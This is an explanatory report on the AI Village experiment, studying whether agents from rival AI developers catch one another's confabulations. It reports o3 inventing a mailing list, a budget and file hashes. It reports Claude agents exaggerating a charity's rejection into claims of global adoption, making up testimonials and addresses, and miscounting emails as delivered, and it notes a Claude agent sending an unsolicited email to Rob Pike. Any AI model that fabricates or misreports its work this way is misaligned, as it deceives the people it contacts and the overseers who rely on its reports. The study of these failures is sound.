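# Do AI agents from different developers catch each other's mistakes? Evidence from the AI Village and similar experiments

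## What is the AI Village, and what counts as catching another agent's mistake?

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents from competing companies work side by side on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or holding an event in a park. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loch, which lets it use a computer, send messages and keep notes. AI Digest, a project of the American non-profit Sage, has run the Village on weekdays since April 2025 and streams it on a website where anyone can watch the agents or read their past messages.

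The Village is useful for studying whether agents catch each other's mistakes because its agents come from different companies. AI companies have begun to offer systems in which agents delegate to one another and grade one another's work. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, points out in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that such features partly depend on every agent sharing a model family. A checker may well have the same blind spots as an agent from its own family, but might not share those of an agent from another company. The Village offers about twenty months of agents from rival developers working alongside each other, including episodes where the checking plainly failed, such as an invented list of 93 contacts in 2025.

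### From four agents to more than thirty

The idea for the AI Village came from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal, and streaming the result. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, AI Digest tried the format with four agents: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. AI Digest's own pages differ by a day on when this began. Its founder, Binksmith, gives 1 April 2025 in *How the AI Village works*, while the timeline on AI Digest's site dates the first goal to 2 April. The day numbers used for Village events fit the later date.

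AI Digest sets a goal by posting a message in the agents' group chat and repeats it in each agent's prompt. The first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as possible. The agents had about two hours a day, and people watching the stream could write in the same chat. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* reports that in the first week the agents searched the web, wrote Google Docs, settled on Helen Keller International and opened a fundraising page. They had raised $1,984 by the time the goal ended in May, $1,481 of it for that charity and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. While they worked, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o, o3 replaced o1, and on 24 April Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which brought a third developer into the group.

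The working day grew to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. Binksmith's account from June 2026 still gives four hours a day and a little over fifteen agents, but by August Kozobarich counted 27 agents working eight hours. A later copy of Binksmith's account, on the AI Village newsletter's site, gives the hours as 9am to 5pm Pacific time, although the four-hour figure still appears further down the page. An agent's notes from 4 December 2026, on AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, show the same eight-hour schedule.

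The best guide to the late-2026 roster is a chart on AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* page. It lists 38 models that worked in the Village between that agent's arrival in July and late November: 14 from Anthropic, 12 from OpenAI, four from Google, two each from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and one each from xAI and Meta. The chart doesn't exactly match the roster, because Gemini 2.5 Pro has since left and the chart omits Claude Fable 5.2, which was leading the group's project at the time.

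### One turn of the loop

Nearly every Village agent has the same scaffold, which is the software around the model (its prompt, tools, memory and turn-taking). At each turn, the Village's server sends the model a prompt with basic information about its situation, a list of tools, the agent's memory file, the latest messages in the group chat, and the agent's recent actions with the thoughts that went with them. The model replies with one action, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing text or posting a message. The server carries it out, takes a screenshot of the agent's screen, and includes the screenshot in the next prompt.

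A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent must periodically drop its detailed history. In a process called memory consolidation, the scaffold prompts the agent about every 40 actions to write down what to keep. The agent adds this note to the end of its memory file, then starts a new session with the file but without the detailed history. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it, and AI Digest sets a minimum length so that the agent doesn't delete nearly everything. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

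Claude Opus 4.5 has averaged 117 computer actions an hour, so consolidating every forty actions means doing so about every twenty minutes, or more than twenty times in an eight-hour day. Binksmith said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*The AI Village*, mid-2025) that agents in the early Village could instead add one line to their memory after each chat message or computer session.

The common scaffold has small exceptions. Gemini agents get extra reminders about clicking. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images and works only through text commands, so it cannot use a screenshot that settles a disagreement for the other agents. AI Digest also ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. This is some evidence that the scaffold does not explain everything the agents do,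 though it rests on one model and on the staff's impressions.

Each agent has its own Linux machine, email account and Google account. The agents share a group chat, code repositories and any documents they open to one another. Tekofsky reports that they worked out only on Day 35 that they had separate machines, after weeks of assuming they were all using the same one. Because the machines are separate, when an agent reports that it has sent an email or that a button on a website is broken, the others cannot see its screen to check. They can ask for proof, test the claim from their own machines, or accept the report without checking.

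### How a false statement travels

Information spreads fastest through the group chat. Anything an agent posts there appears in the next prompt of every agent in the same room, and it looks the same whether the author checked it or made it up. Agents see only recent messages, so by the afternoon a claim from the morning has dropped out of view unless somebody wrote it down. They can search older material with a tool that passes their question to another AI, which reads the chat transcript for the period and writes an answer. This can establish that somebody posted a claim, but not that the claim was true.

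Shared files are slower than chat but last longer. Once an agent copies a claim from the chat into a planning document or a repository, an agent that joins a month later will find it with no record of who first made it or on what grounds. Kozobarich describes agents picking up another agent's hallucination, documenting it and then basing decisions on it.

Mistakes are hardest to spot when they spread through an agent's own memory, because the agent that made the mistake is also the one misled by it. Kozobarich observes that within a session, agents often notice a mismatch and check their action logs. After several rounds of summary, only the conclusion is left. "I think the form went through" becomes "form submitted", and the next session starts from that version. Claude Opus 4.5 described the loss: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

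Compressing a memory file can add things as well as lose them. The AI Village newsletter *More capable AI, less money raised* describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents were talking in circles on a social network for AI agents and put a note in its memory to avoid those threads. When it later compressed the file, the note became a dramatic concern about sanity, although no other agent had told it anything false.

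A memory can also go out of date without containing a false statement. According to Claude Opus 5's notes from November 2026, twice in a row the go-ahead for a task arrived in the chat while the agent was consolidating its memory, so the plan it carried into the next session was already out of date. To fix this, it wrote a standing instruction to reread the last ten or so chat events before claiming any work.

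### Conditions that changed

In spring 2025, human viewers could write in the Village's group chat, but by late 2026 they no longer could. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them, so either a false statement or its correction might have come from a viewer. Binksmith dates this period to April–August 2025, but Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the chat closed midway through a contest to sell merchandise, which ran from 26 June to the middle of July. For cases in the weeks where these accounts disagree, it is worth checking the chat itself before crediting the agents with working anything out alone. AI Digest's staff still post there, typically one message to launch the goal and one to four more in a week.

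As the group grew, AI Digest usually split the chat into two rooms. #best has the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus the strongest open-source model, and everyone else goes to #rest. In June 2026, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* page, four agents in #best were organising a real event in San Francisco while eleven in #rest were surprising one another. Because #best has only one model per company, any challenge there must come from another developer's agent. A challenge in #rest might come from an agent by the same developer, and the room has more agents who could raise one.

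The third big change concerns messages to people outside the Village. On Christmas Day 2025, while the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who was furious about it. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the Village's public data and objected above all that no human had reviewed the email. AI Digest responded by changing the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited emails. Agents now have to request approval before they contact a person or post to a site meant for people, but not for replies or messages to AIs elsewhere. A staff member therefore sees many claims before they leave the Village. Approval depends on whether the message would be of real value to the recipient, which is not the same as checking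 that it is true.

AI Digest also removes agents occasionally, and it retired o3 after the agent had repeatedly spread false information for months. So the later rosters are a slightly selected group.

### What counts as a catch

Suppose the agents are planning a public talk, and a Gemini agent posts in the chat that the city library has confirmed a room for Saturday at two, when it has only drafted the request. The post is a confabulation, a false statement that an agent produces and treats as fact. Many people call this a hallucination. A statement can be a confabulation without any sign that the agent meant to deceive, and such signs are rare in the Village. AI Digest's staff reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning in 2025 and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it.

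An agent busy with its own task can miss a post, and an agent in the other room can't see it. Some agents avoid reading posts on purpose. In November 2026, the memory file on AI Digest's *Kimi K3* page contained an instruction to ignore all posts by other agents, written during a four-month period when each agent had its own goal. Silence after a false statement is therefore weak evidence that the other agents failed to notice it. Agents also post at very different rates. On the chart with 38 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent about 21 chat messages an hour and Claude Opus 4.6 sent one every five hours. An agent that rarely posts will make few public corrections, even if it is good at spotting mistakes.

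In the library case, a Claude agent writes "venue confirmed" in the shared plan and a GPT agent puts the address on a poster. Both are uptake, which means that another agent repeats, records or acts on a confabulation. On Friday a second GPT agent checks the library's public calendar, finds the room free at two, and posts that nobody has booked it. That is a catch, which means that an agent correctly points out another agent's false statement or mistake. A developer family is all the models made by one company. The Gemini agent that made the claim and the GPT agent that caught it belong to different families, so this is a cross-developer catch. If a second Gemini agent had caught the mistake, it would be a catch within the family. If a viewer or someone at AI Digest had caught it, it would be a human catch, like the one during the first fundraiser, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up a donor's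 email address and a person had to tell it that the address was not real. If the first Gemini agent had checked its own drafts folder and withdrawn the claim, it would have corrected itself, which does not count as a catch.

Even with the definition fixed, raw counts of cross-developer catches need careful interpretation. The 38 models on that chart form 703 possible pairs, and 537 of them (76%) join models from different companies. If agents caught one another's errors at random, about three in four catches would be cross-developer. The real figure would depend on which agents were present that day and in which room, but the roster alone would lead one to expect many such catches.

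The library mistake is only partly resolved when the GPT agent posts its finding. The plan and the poster still need correcting. The Claude agent may also have consolidated its memory in the meantime, in which case its memory file still lists the room as confirmed, and the agent may put the claim back into the plan on Monday. Each case therefore has several stages to examine: an agent makes a mistake, others see it, others adopt it, someone challenges it, and the group resolves it or fails to.

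Suppose instead that the library did confirm the room, by email to the Gemini agent, and its public calendar was out of date. The GPT agent posts the same message with the same confidence, and the others cancel the talk. The chat looks the same as it did for the real catch, but this is a false correction, in which an agent persuades others that a true statement is false or that an innocent agent is guilty.

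Telling the two apart takes an outside record, which is evidence that does not depend on any agent's word, such as a form's response page, a sent-mail folder or a server log. For the Christmas email to Rob Pike, the record was Claude Opus 4.5's sent folder. The agent reported three times that it had not yet sent the message, then reported that it had, noting that the folder's count had gone from 58 to 59. In the autumn of 2026, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, another agent searched 17 months of Village logs for cases where agents reported doing something and the log of their commands showed otherwise. Outside records can also be wrong, as the library's stale calendar would be, and for many episodes in the Village nobody has looked one up. AI Digest's summaries of what each agent did can't replace these records, because a Claude model writes them and AI Digest labels them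 as possibly inaccurate.

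## How did an invented list of 93 contacts become every agent's belief?

In June 2025, four agents from three developers spent much of four working days looking for a mailing list that one of them had made up. This is the best-documented case in the Village of agents accepting another agent's false claim, and AI Digest's accounts don't describe any agent catching the error.

The agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They started on 16 May, Day 45 of the Village, and finished with a gathering in a San Francisco park on 18 June. By the time the list appeared, the agents were o3 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Since o3 was the only OpenAI agent left, any other agent that challenged it would have been catching a mistake by another developer's model.

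AI Digest published two accounts of the episode. Its staff wrote *Season 2 Recap* shortly after the event, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary on the goal's page, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. That page also quotes chat messages from staff, with the day and time of each, and these quotations are better evidence than the summary.

### The budget and the phone

o3 had invented something before the list. On 15 May, while the agents were still settling on their goal, o3 was comparing venues at $460 to $920. When asked about payment, it mentioned charging "the shared Agent Village credit card". According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, Binksmith replied that the card did not exist and was probably a hallucination, and the agents turned to crowdfunding and ticket sales.

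According to the staff recap, o3 started the venue search with an imaginary budget, which may be the same thing as the credit card. The agents went on planning as if they had money, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with a venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500. Any agent could have asked the staff whether there was a budget. Viewers in the chat told the agents there wasn't one.

When the Oakland library did not answer the agents' emails, Claude Opus 4 concluded that somebody would have to call. No agent could speak or hear. Opus recognised that it couldn't make the call, and Sonnet emailed the staff to ask a human to do it. o3 insisted that it had the calls covered, and a newspaper feature, *Bot on earth?*, reports that it planned to use its "personal phone". The other agents could have checked this, because they ran in the same scaffold as o3 and could see that it gave them no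 way to call. The two Claude agents looked for another route, but AI Digest does not report that either of them told the group that o3's phone didn't exist, so at most they doubted it privately. Ten minutes after Sonnet's email, a viewer offered to make the call.

o3 was also not the only agent inventing things. o4-mini, which was in the Village only briefly that May, announced on its first day that the story was about 4,500 words long, without having opened it. Binksmith caught that one too.

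Over 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue, Sonnet sent three and Opus sent four. AI Digest's staff suspect the search would have gone much better with a Claude agent in charge. On Day 70, Binksmith told the agents to stop looking and pick a public park, and o3 chose Dolores Park.

### The list, step by step

With the place settled, Sonnet made a sign-up form and began promoting the event on Twitter. Then o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people and a "personal alumni Slack" (a private chat group), neither of which it had. The other agents couldn't look inside o3's accounts. They could have asked it to paste five of the names into the chat, but AI Digest does not report that any of them did.

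o3 may have been misled by its own invention. Tekofsky writes that it habitually filled gaps with plausible placeholder data when it couldn't find the real thing, and later forgot that the data was fake. On that account the list was a confabulation and not a lie.

o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the agents' story. At that moment Sonnet had the best evidence in the group. It had just made the only file of that name, and there was nothing in it. But the name would mislead anyone who came across it later, since "Export" suggests a copy of data that exists somewhere else.

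All four agents then spent hours searching Google Drive for a spreadsheet of the missing contacts. Every search came back empty, which was weak outside evidence that the list did not exist, but the agents took it to mean that the file was lost.

During the search, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that did not exist. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, so two people can confirm that they have the same file by comparing hashes. o3's hashes looked rigorous, but nobody could check them without the files. The other agents could have asked o3 to attach the files. o3 used hashes habitually, and according to AI Digest's *o3*, the model later put them in the evidence bundles it made for a project on reducing poverty.

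Several viewers repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. They had some reason to discount viewers, since people in the same chat were also asking them for emails about budgies and urging them to look at pictures of cats. Still, they could have tested the viewers' claim by asking o3 for a single name from the list.

Claude Opus 4 then tried to "rebuild" the list from its own mailbox, a real outside record that held no trace of 93 people. The resulting mailing list contained the agents themselves and the AI Digest helpdesk. Opus had used the mailbox to fill in the list, though it could have used it to check whether the list had ever existed. Sonnet did much the same and added the addresses of three venues. Later o3 added some San Francisco media outlets.

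By Day 73, Friday 13 June, the agents apparently believed that their sign-up form had received responses and lost them. Binksmith told them that day that this was categorically wrong, and that they remembered it because "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". Binksmith did not mention 93 contacts in the message, but AI Digest includes it in its goal page's entry about the list. If this is the same belief, the contacts had changed in a few days from people o3 knew to people who had signed up.

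The sign-up version was easy to check because a Google Form keeps its responses on a separate page. On Day 76, the following Monday, the agents thought nobody had confirmed for an event two days away. Opus checked the form's responses and found eight real sign-ups. They had been coming in for some time, probably while the agents were searching for the 93 contacts.

The agents gave up after four days and acknowledged that the list had never existed. Twenty-three people came to the park. AI Digest does not say whether Binksmith's message persuaded the agents, though the dates fit. Unlike a viewer's flat denial, the message explained how the false note had got into every agent's memory.

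### The dates and the cost

The two accounts disagree about when this happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary dates the discovery that the list was a hallucination to Day 63, Tuesday 3 June. If that were right, the agents would have kept believing in lost contacts for nine working days, until Binksmith's message on Day 73.

The staff recap supports a later date because it places o3's invention of the list after the choice of Dolores Park, which followed Binksmith's instruction on Day 70, Tuesday 10 June. Tuesday to Friday of that week is exactly four working days. The summary is also imprecise about dates elsewhere. It puts GPT-4.1's departure on Day 48 (19 May), while AI Digest's timeline gives 22 May. The most likely period for the search is therefore 10 to 13 June, if the staff told the story in order. o3 could have mentioned the list in early June without anyone following it up.

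The Village ran two hours a day at the time, so the four-day search took eight hours. AI Digest gives the length of the goal as 48 "agent hours", but this figure counts the hours the Village ran, however many agents were working. The goal lasted 24 weekdays, which at two hours each makes 48. The search therefore took a sixth of the goal's running time. Summed across agents, it took 32 of roughly 190 hours.

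Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours. The real loss was probably smaller, since that figure would require all four agents to have done nothing else for four whole sessions. On Day 71, in the middle of the search by this report's dating, they were also making one sign-up form after another and trying dozens of times to share a working link. Still, the lost time fell in the last full week before the event.

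### Did the belief travel by message or by file?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, uses the list to show how a whole group can come to rely on a fabrication as fact.

They divide the episode into two processes. First there is a cascade, in which one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid input. Then the group's shared beliefs move away from the truth even though each agent reasons soundly from what it has, which they call shared-understanding drift. Opus's rebuild fits this drift well. If 93 contacts had existed and the file was now empty, restoring them from old emails would have been sensible.

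Reid and colleagues' account of how the belief spread is less convincing. They write that the shared file system carried it from agent to agent "with no message ever being sent". But earlier, they and AI Digest both describe o3 asking Sonnet to look up the list, which was a message. Binksmith's diagnosis, written during the episode, was about the agents' memories and did not mention a file. So at most, the file took over after the belief had started to spread. Reid and colleagues also say that every agent that came across the file took its existence as proof, a step AI Digest does not describe.

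Somebody reading the chat could have stopped the list at o3's first request. Watching the chat would not be much of a safeguard if beliefs could spread through files alone.

Reid and colleagues suggest keeping human-readable logs of changes to shared files and labelling each file with who made it and on what evidence. Such a label would have shown whether Sonnet had created the empty file or found it. They admit that none of their measures is a clean fix.

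They call a group of models from different companies a "real but limited barrier", because the Village's agents were already mixed and the error spread anyway. The case supports "limited", since all three agents that took up o3's claim came from other companies, and two of the three companies had no part in making it up. Evidence that the barrier is "real" has to come from elsewhere, because nobody ran the same month with four agents from one company for comparison.

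Their last remedy is to remove the agent. AI Digest did this to o3, though not only because of the list. By then, o3 had also invented a vote count and, according to AI Digest's post *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, merchandise sales. AI Digest says o3 left on Sunday, 30 November 2025, five and a half months after the search ended, but o3's own memory file dates its last session to Friday the 28th. The removal was closer to a retirement with notice than to the ban Reid and colleagues describe, since o3 spent its last day preparing handover files and AI Digest lets retired agents return with their memories intact.

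### Was it sycophantic agreement?

Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement", the tendency of language models to go along with whoever is talking to them. Carrigan takes up this explanation in *Why we need a machine sociology #4* and thinks the way such groups are set up makes agents too credulous toward one another. He is offering a second interpretation of the same evidence.

Figures on o3's profile page offer some support. AI Digest counted 192 requests that o3 made to other agents over seven months. The others agreed to 96% of them and followed through on 71%, and o3 agreed to all 51 requests that other agents made of it. A request to look up a list implies that the list exists, so Sonnet could adopt the claim just by being helpful, without considering whether it was true. Because the figures cover the full seven months and count requests rather than factual claims, they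 show a general habit of agreeing, not what happened that week.

Sycophancy doesn't easily explain the whole episode, because the agents did not give in to the viewers. Developers train these models to be agreeable mainly to people, and several people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Sycophancy could be the full explanation only if agents defer more to one another than to humans, or more to a majority than to a single voice. Either is possible, but there was no majority when Sonnet made the file.

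The agents may have been deferring to o3 as a leader, which could explain why Sonnet did as it was told. The staff call o3 forceful, and it gave more orders than it received. Among the 17 agents on AI Digest's chart, only o4-mini did so by a wider hourly margin. However, o3 followed through on 82% of what others asked of it, and they followed through on its requests at a lower rate, which doesn't look like special authority. Sonnet also went to the staff for help when o3 claimed to have a phone.

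A better explanation for why the belief lasted is that the agents' notes no longer showed where their claims came from. On 14 May, about a month before the search, Binksmith had told the agents to stop recording things in Google Docs, where they kept getting stuck, and to use their memories instead. They saved this advice with "do-not-prune" flags. The advice was reasonable, but a note in memory about a 93-person list looks the same as a note about something the agent has checked, and it outlasts any correction that a viewer makes only in the chat. According to the staff recap, the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them into memory. Binksmith gave the agents the same explanation.

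The loss of sources does not explain why the agents wrote the list down at all. Plenty of true information never reached the group's memory. For example, Gemini made some good artwork for the story and emailed one image to all the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest's staff say they don't know why some information sticks and some does not. One difference is that the list came with a task and the image did not.

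The file name may have mattered between these two stages. Once a file called "Export-93" existed, agents would naturally have asked where its contents had gone instead of whether there had ever been a list. That would explain the search, the rebuilding and the later talk of lost responses. But this explanation has the least direct support of those given here, and it depends on nobody having checked the file's details in Google Drive, which show who created a file and when.

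The most likely explanation is that Sonnet accepted o3's list out of agreeableness, and that the agents' own memories then kept them believing it when viewers challenged it. The Village's stored memory files could test this by showing when each agent first wrote the list down and whether its note mentioned o3 or the file. Laboratory work is less helpful for explaining why the belief lasted. Reid and colleagues point out that current conformity benchmarks measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer, but not how long it keeps that answer after someone corrects it, which is what took up the four days in the Village.

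### The correction that agents took for gaslighting

Kozobarich describes a similar-sounding incident in which agents in the Village hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it didn't exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. In a history of the Village, an agent later called this a formative moment in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

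This is probably a different incident from the 93-person list. The search for the list lasted four days, not one, and ended with the agents admitting that the list had never existed, whereas in the history they side with their own experience. Kozobarich also gives no date and does not name the document, o3 or the event in the park, which would be odd omissions if this were the Village's best-known hallucination. Without a date, though, the two could still be the same incident, because according to the history the agents "first confronted" such a denial here, and the list affair, in the Village's third month, is early enough to fit.

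The agent that wrote the history could not have remembered either episode. It was the second Claude Opus 4.5, which ran in the Claude Code scaffold, and AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* shows that it joined on 26 January 2026, seven months after the search for the list. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal*, it contributed more than 20 historical documents the following month to an archive the agents were building, and the passage Kozobarich quotes probably comes from one of them. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, which covers the same weeks, says visitors to the agents' timeline can search for "RESONANCE" and follow "the collective hallucination saga". If the two incidents are the same after all, AI Digest was describing as a hallucination an episode that the agent had presented as a brave stand.

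The agents' evidence for the document was logs in which they searched for it and discussed whether it was real. Kozobarich notes that such logs prove only that the search took place. An agent that joined later and read them would find a lot of activity around a document and could easily conclude that it had existed.

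## What other mistakes spread through the group or went unnoticed?

The invented mailing list spread from one agent to the other three. Later in 2025, the Village's agents also made shared mistakes that copying doesn't explain. Several of them made the same mistake separately, or all of them overlooked a missing piece of work, or nobody objected to a plan the group couldn't carry out. An agent can stop a copied claim by asking the agent that made it for proof, but it can find missing work only by comparing the finished work with the plan. When agents share a bad habit, a second agent can help catch the resulting mistakes only if it doesn't have that habit.

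### How two rejections became worldwide adoption

On 20 October 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page where people can see which government benefits they may qualify for. Reddit blocked the agents' attempts to advertise it, and on 28 October Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered the agents to email charities instead, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can*. The four Claude models then in the Village (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, 3.7 Sonnet and Haiku 4.5) sent most of the emails.

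Only one charity, Heifer International, sent a real answer. It replied separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, through different representatives, and turned both down. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows these replies through the agents' later emails. Heifer told Sonnet 4.5 only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection process was complex. In its reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 inferred from the polite refusal that Heifer had "read and reviewed our tool". It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.

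The agents made stronger claims in their emails than in the chat. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the page loaded, though o3 had run that test, and said in another email that Heifer's Senior Director had done the testing. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and made up one or two more charities that were about to adopt it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made roughly the same claims and added that Heifer saw potential in the tool for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1 began by combining the rejection it had received with Sonnet 4.5's claims of endorsement. Tens of emails later, it was describing a tool "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". In the most inflated version, which Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million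 people and had cut manual screening time by 90%. The agents found Heifer's refusal in their inboxes on 29 October and the goal ended on the 31st, so the claim probably grew this far within three working days.

Opus 4.1 had the best chance of stopping it, because it had read its own rejection correctly. Its memory file recorded both that rejection and Sonnet 4.5's social proof. Tekofsky calls this doublethink, meaning that the agent held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. A milder reading works for the early emails, since two Heifer employees might have reacted differently. The notes could then both have been true, and Opus 4.1 had no particular reason to doubt Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.1 copied only the social proof and invented the rest, including a global deployment that appeared in neither note.

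The other agents couldn't read the worst versions, which were in the senders' own mailboxes. "Declined but validated", however, went out to the whole group, and any agent could have asked Sonnet 4.5 to paste Heifer's reply into the chat. AI Digest doesn't describe any agent doing so. The claim also got into AI Digest's record of the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary on the goal's page, which mentions one polite decline from Heifer and adds that the charity "had at least reviewed the screener". Sonnet 4.5 was also the first to misread Heifer's reply this way, which started the trouble.

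The next goal offers a rough comparison, because no misread letter was circulating in the chat and the Claude models still made things up. From 3 November the agents built a daily word puzzle, a clone of the *New York Times* game Connections, and promoted it to journalists, podcasters and others. In its first emails, Sonnet 4.5 told the host of a gaming channel that it had followed the channel "for years". The other Claude models stayed accurate for about five to ten emails. Then Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game, Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a daily warm-up, and 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and engagement figures. By the end the game had had 25 visitors, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*.

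So the Claude agents probably copied less in the Heifer case than it first appears. Sonnet 4.5's misreading gave them a well-known name to exaggerate about, but they exaggerated separately, and did so again when nobody had given them a false claim to start from. Some of the wording may still have spread through the email templates they pasted into the chat during the poverty campaign.

OpenAI's GPT-5 sent only seven emails but, much like the Claudes, repeated the Heifer claim and invented endorsements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, and all of them were truthful. But seven is a small sample, since most of the Claudes took five to ten emails to make a false claim. Gemini may also have had less occasion to cite Heifer, because it spent 28 to 30 October trying to get its email working again while the Claudes were passing the claim around. It could still read the chat, and AI Digest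 doesn't report that it questioned the claim there.

Over the two campaigns, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The agents thought many more had arrived. Haiku 4.5, for example, counted all 60 healthcare emails as delivered because none had bounced, which doesn't show that anybody received them. AI Digest's staff discovered the fabrications, which Tekofsky lists among the reasons for the later rule against unsolicited messages.

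### The belief that everything was broken

Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were honest, but it was often wrong about whether its own computer worked. During the contest to sell merchandise in June and July 2025, it reported repeated system failures and finally published a plea for help from "a trapped AI". It retold the story in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, to which the staff added corrections. Gemini had caused most of the failures by clicking in the wrong place, but there had been one real fault, in the software that gave it a command line, which would have made its mistaken belief harder to correct.

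Other agents made this mistake too. In the same contest, Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that didn't seem to work. A viewer eventually told it that its store name was too long, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*.

AI Digest firmly told Gemini to assume operator error, meaning that the agent was at fault rather than the software. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that this helped while the instruction was at the top of Gemini's memory. The instruction's meaning changed as the memory file was rewritten many times, and by mid-August Gemini was seeing bugs everywhere again.

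By the end of that month, the belief had spread. Gemini was writing reports on the "State of the Platform", and several agents were reporting identical problems at once. On 29 August o3 posted links to two screenshots meant to document the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could open them, but four other agents could not. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that the agents declared this "the most powerful, undeniable evidence of non-deterministic platform failure". A simpler explanation is that o3 had shared the files incorrectly. In October, most of the agents got Google Drive links to work by adding each colleague as an editor by name. All four agents were trying to open the same two files, so their matching error messages were not independent confirmation of a platform failure.

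The following Wednesday, 3 September, during a week when the agents were supposed to be debating one another, Binksmith told them that almost all the bugs they had reported were their own misclicks or misunderstandings, so they should "have a very strong prior on operator error". By Thursday they had dropped the debates and were building bug trackers and retesting the entries. On Friday Claude Opus 4.1 announced a "48% 'Cannot Reproduce' rate across tested bugs", which it said strongly supported Binksmith's view. The message appears in AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*.

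Reproducing a bug means repeating the steps and getting the same failure. A misclick usually won't recur when somebody repeats the steps properly, so Opus 4.1 was right that the 48% figure was evidence of agent error. But 48% isn't the share of bugs that the agents caused. A real but intermittent bug can also fail to reappear, and an agent that misclicks the same way twice will reproduce a bug that doesn't exist. The figure also covers only the bugs that the agents retested, and AI Digest doesn't say how many those were. If the tracker was already close to the 26 entries it had later that month, 48% would be about a dozen. Binksmith's "almost all" is the better estimate, because the staff could watch what the agents clicked.

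The finding did little to change the agents' behavior. Gemini kept trying to file its report, and treated each failed attempt as more proof that the platform was unstable. o3 spent most of the next two weeks working on the tracker, with help from GPT-5. AI Digest had the agents give one another therapy in the last week of September, and its *Give each other therapy* describes an improvement. o3 admitted that it blamed platform bugs by reflex. Gemini made a similar admission, and when several agents corrupted a document by editing it at once, it correctly diagnosed a coordination problem. The improvement was brief. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* reports that on 6 October Binksmith again asked the agents to stop tracking bugs, which he said "are not real". Gemini tried four collaboration tools that week and reported critical bugs in every one.

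It is hard to say how much of this Gemini caused. Tekofsky writes that its claims about broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular observers, go further in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. They describe the Claude agents picking up Gemini's technical-sounding names for its bugs and eventually giving up on tasks they were capable of doing. They call their article "far from a rigorous or scientific document", and nobody has counted how often a Claude agent gave up before and after a Gemini report. Opus 4 had already blamed a working button in the summer, so the most likely account is a mixture, in which the agents misread their own mistakes separately and Gemini gave them an explanation they could all share and confirm for one another.

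Other Gemini models may share this habit. Gemini 3 Pro, which joined later in 2025, also reported bugs. When Binksmith blamed operator error, the model asked for a human volunteer to test them. The volunteer couldn't reproduce them. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, without mentioning Binksmith.

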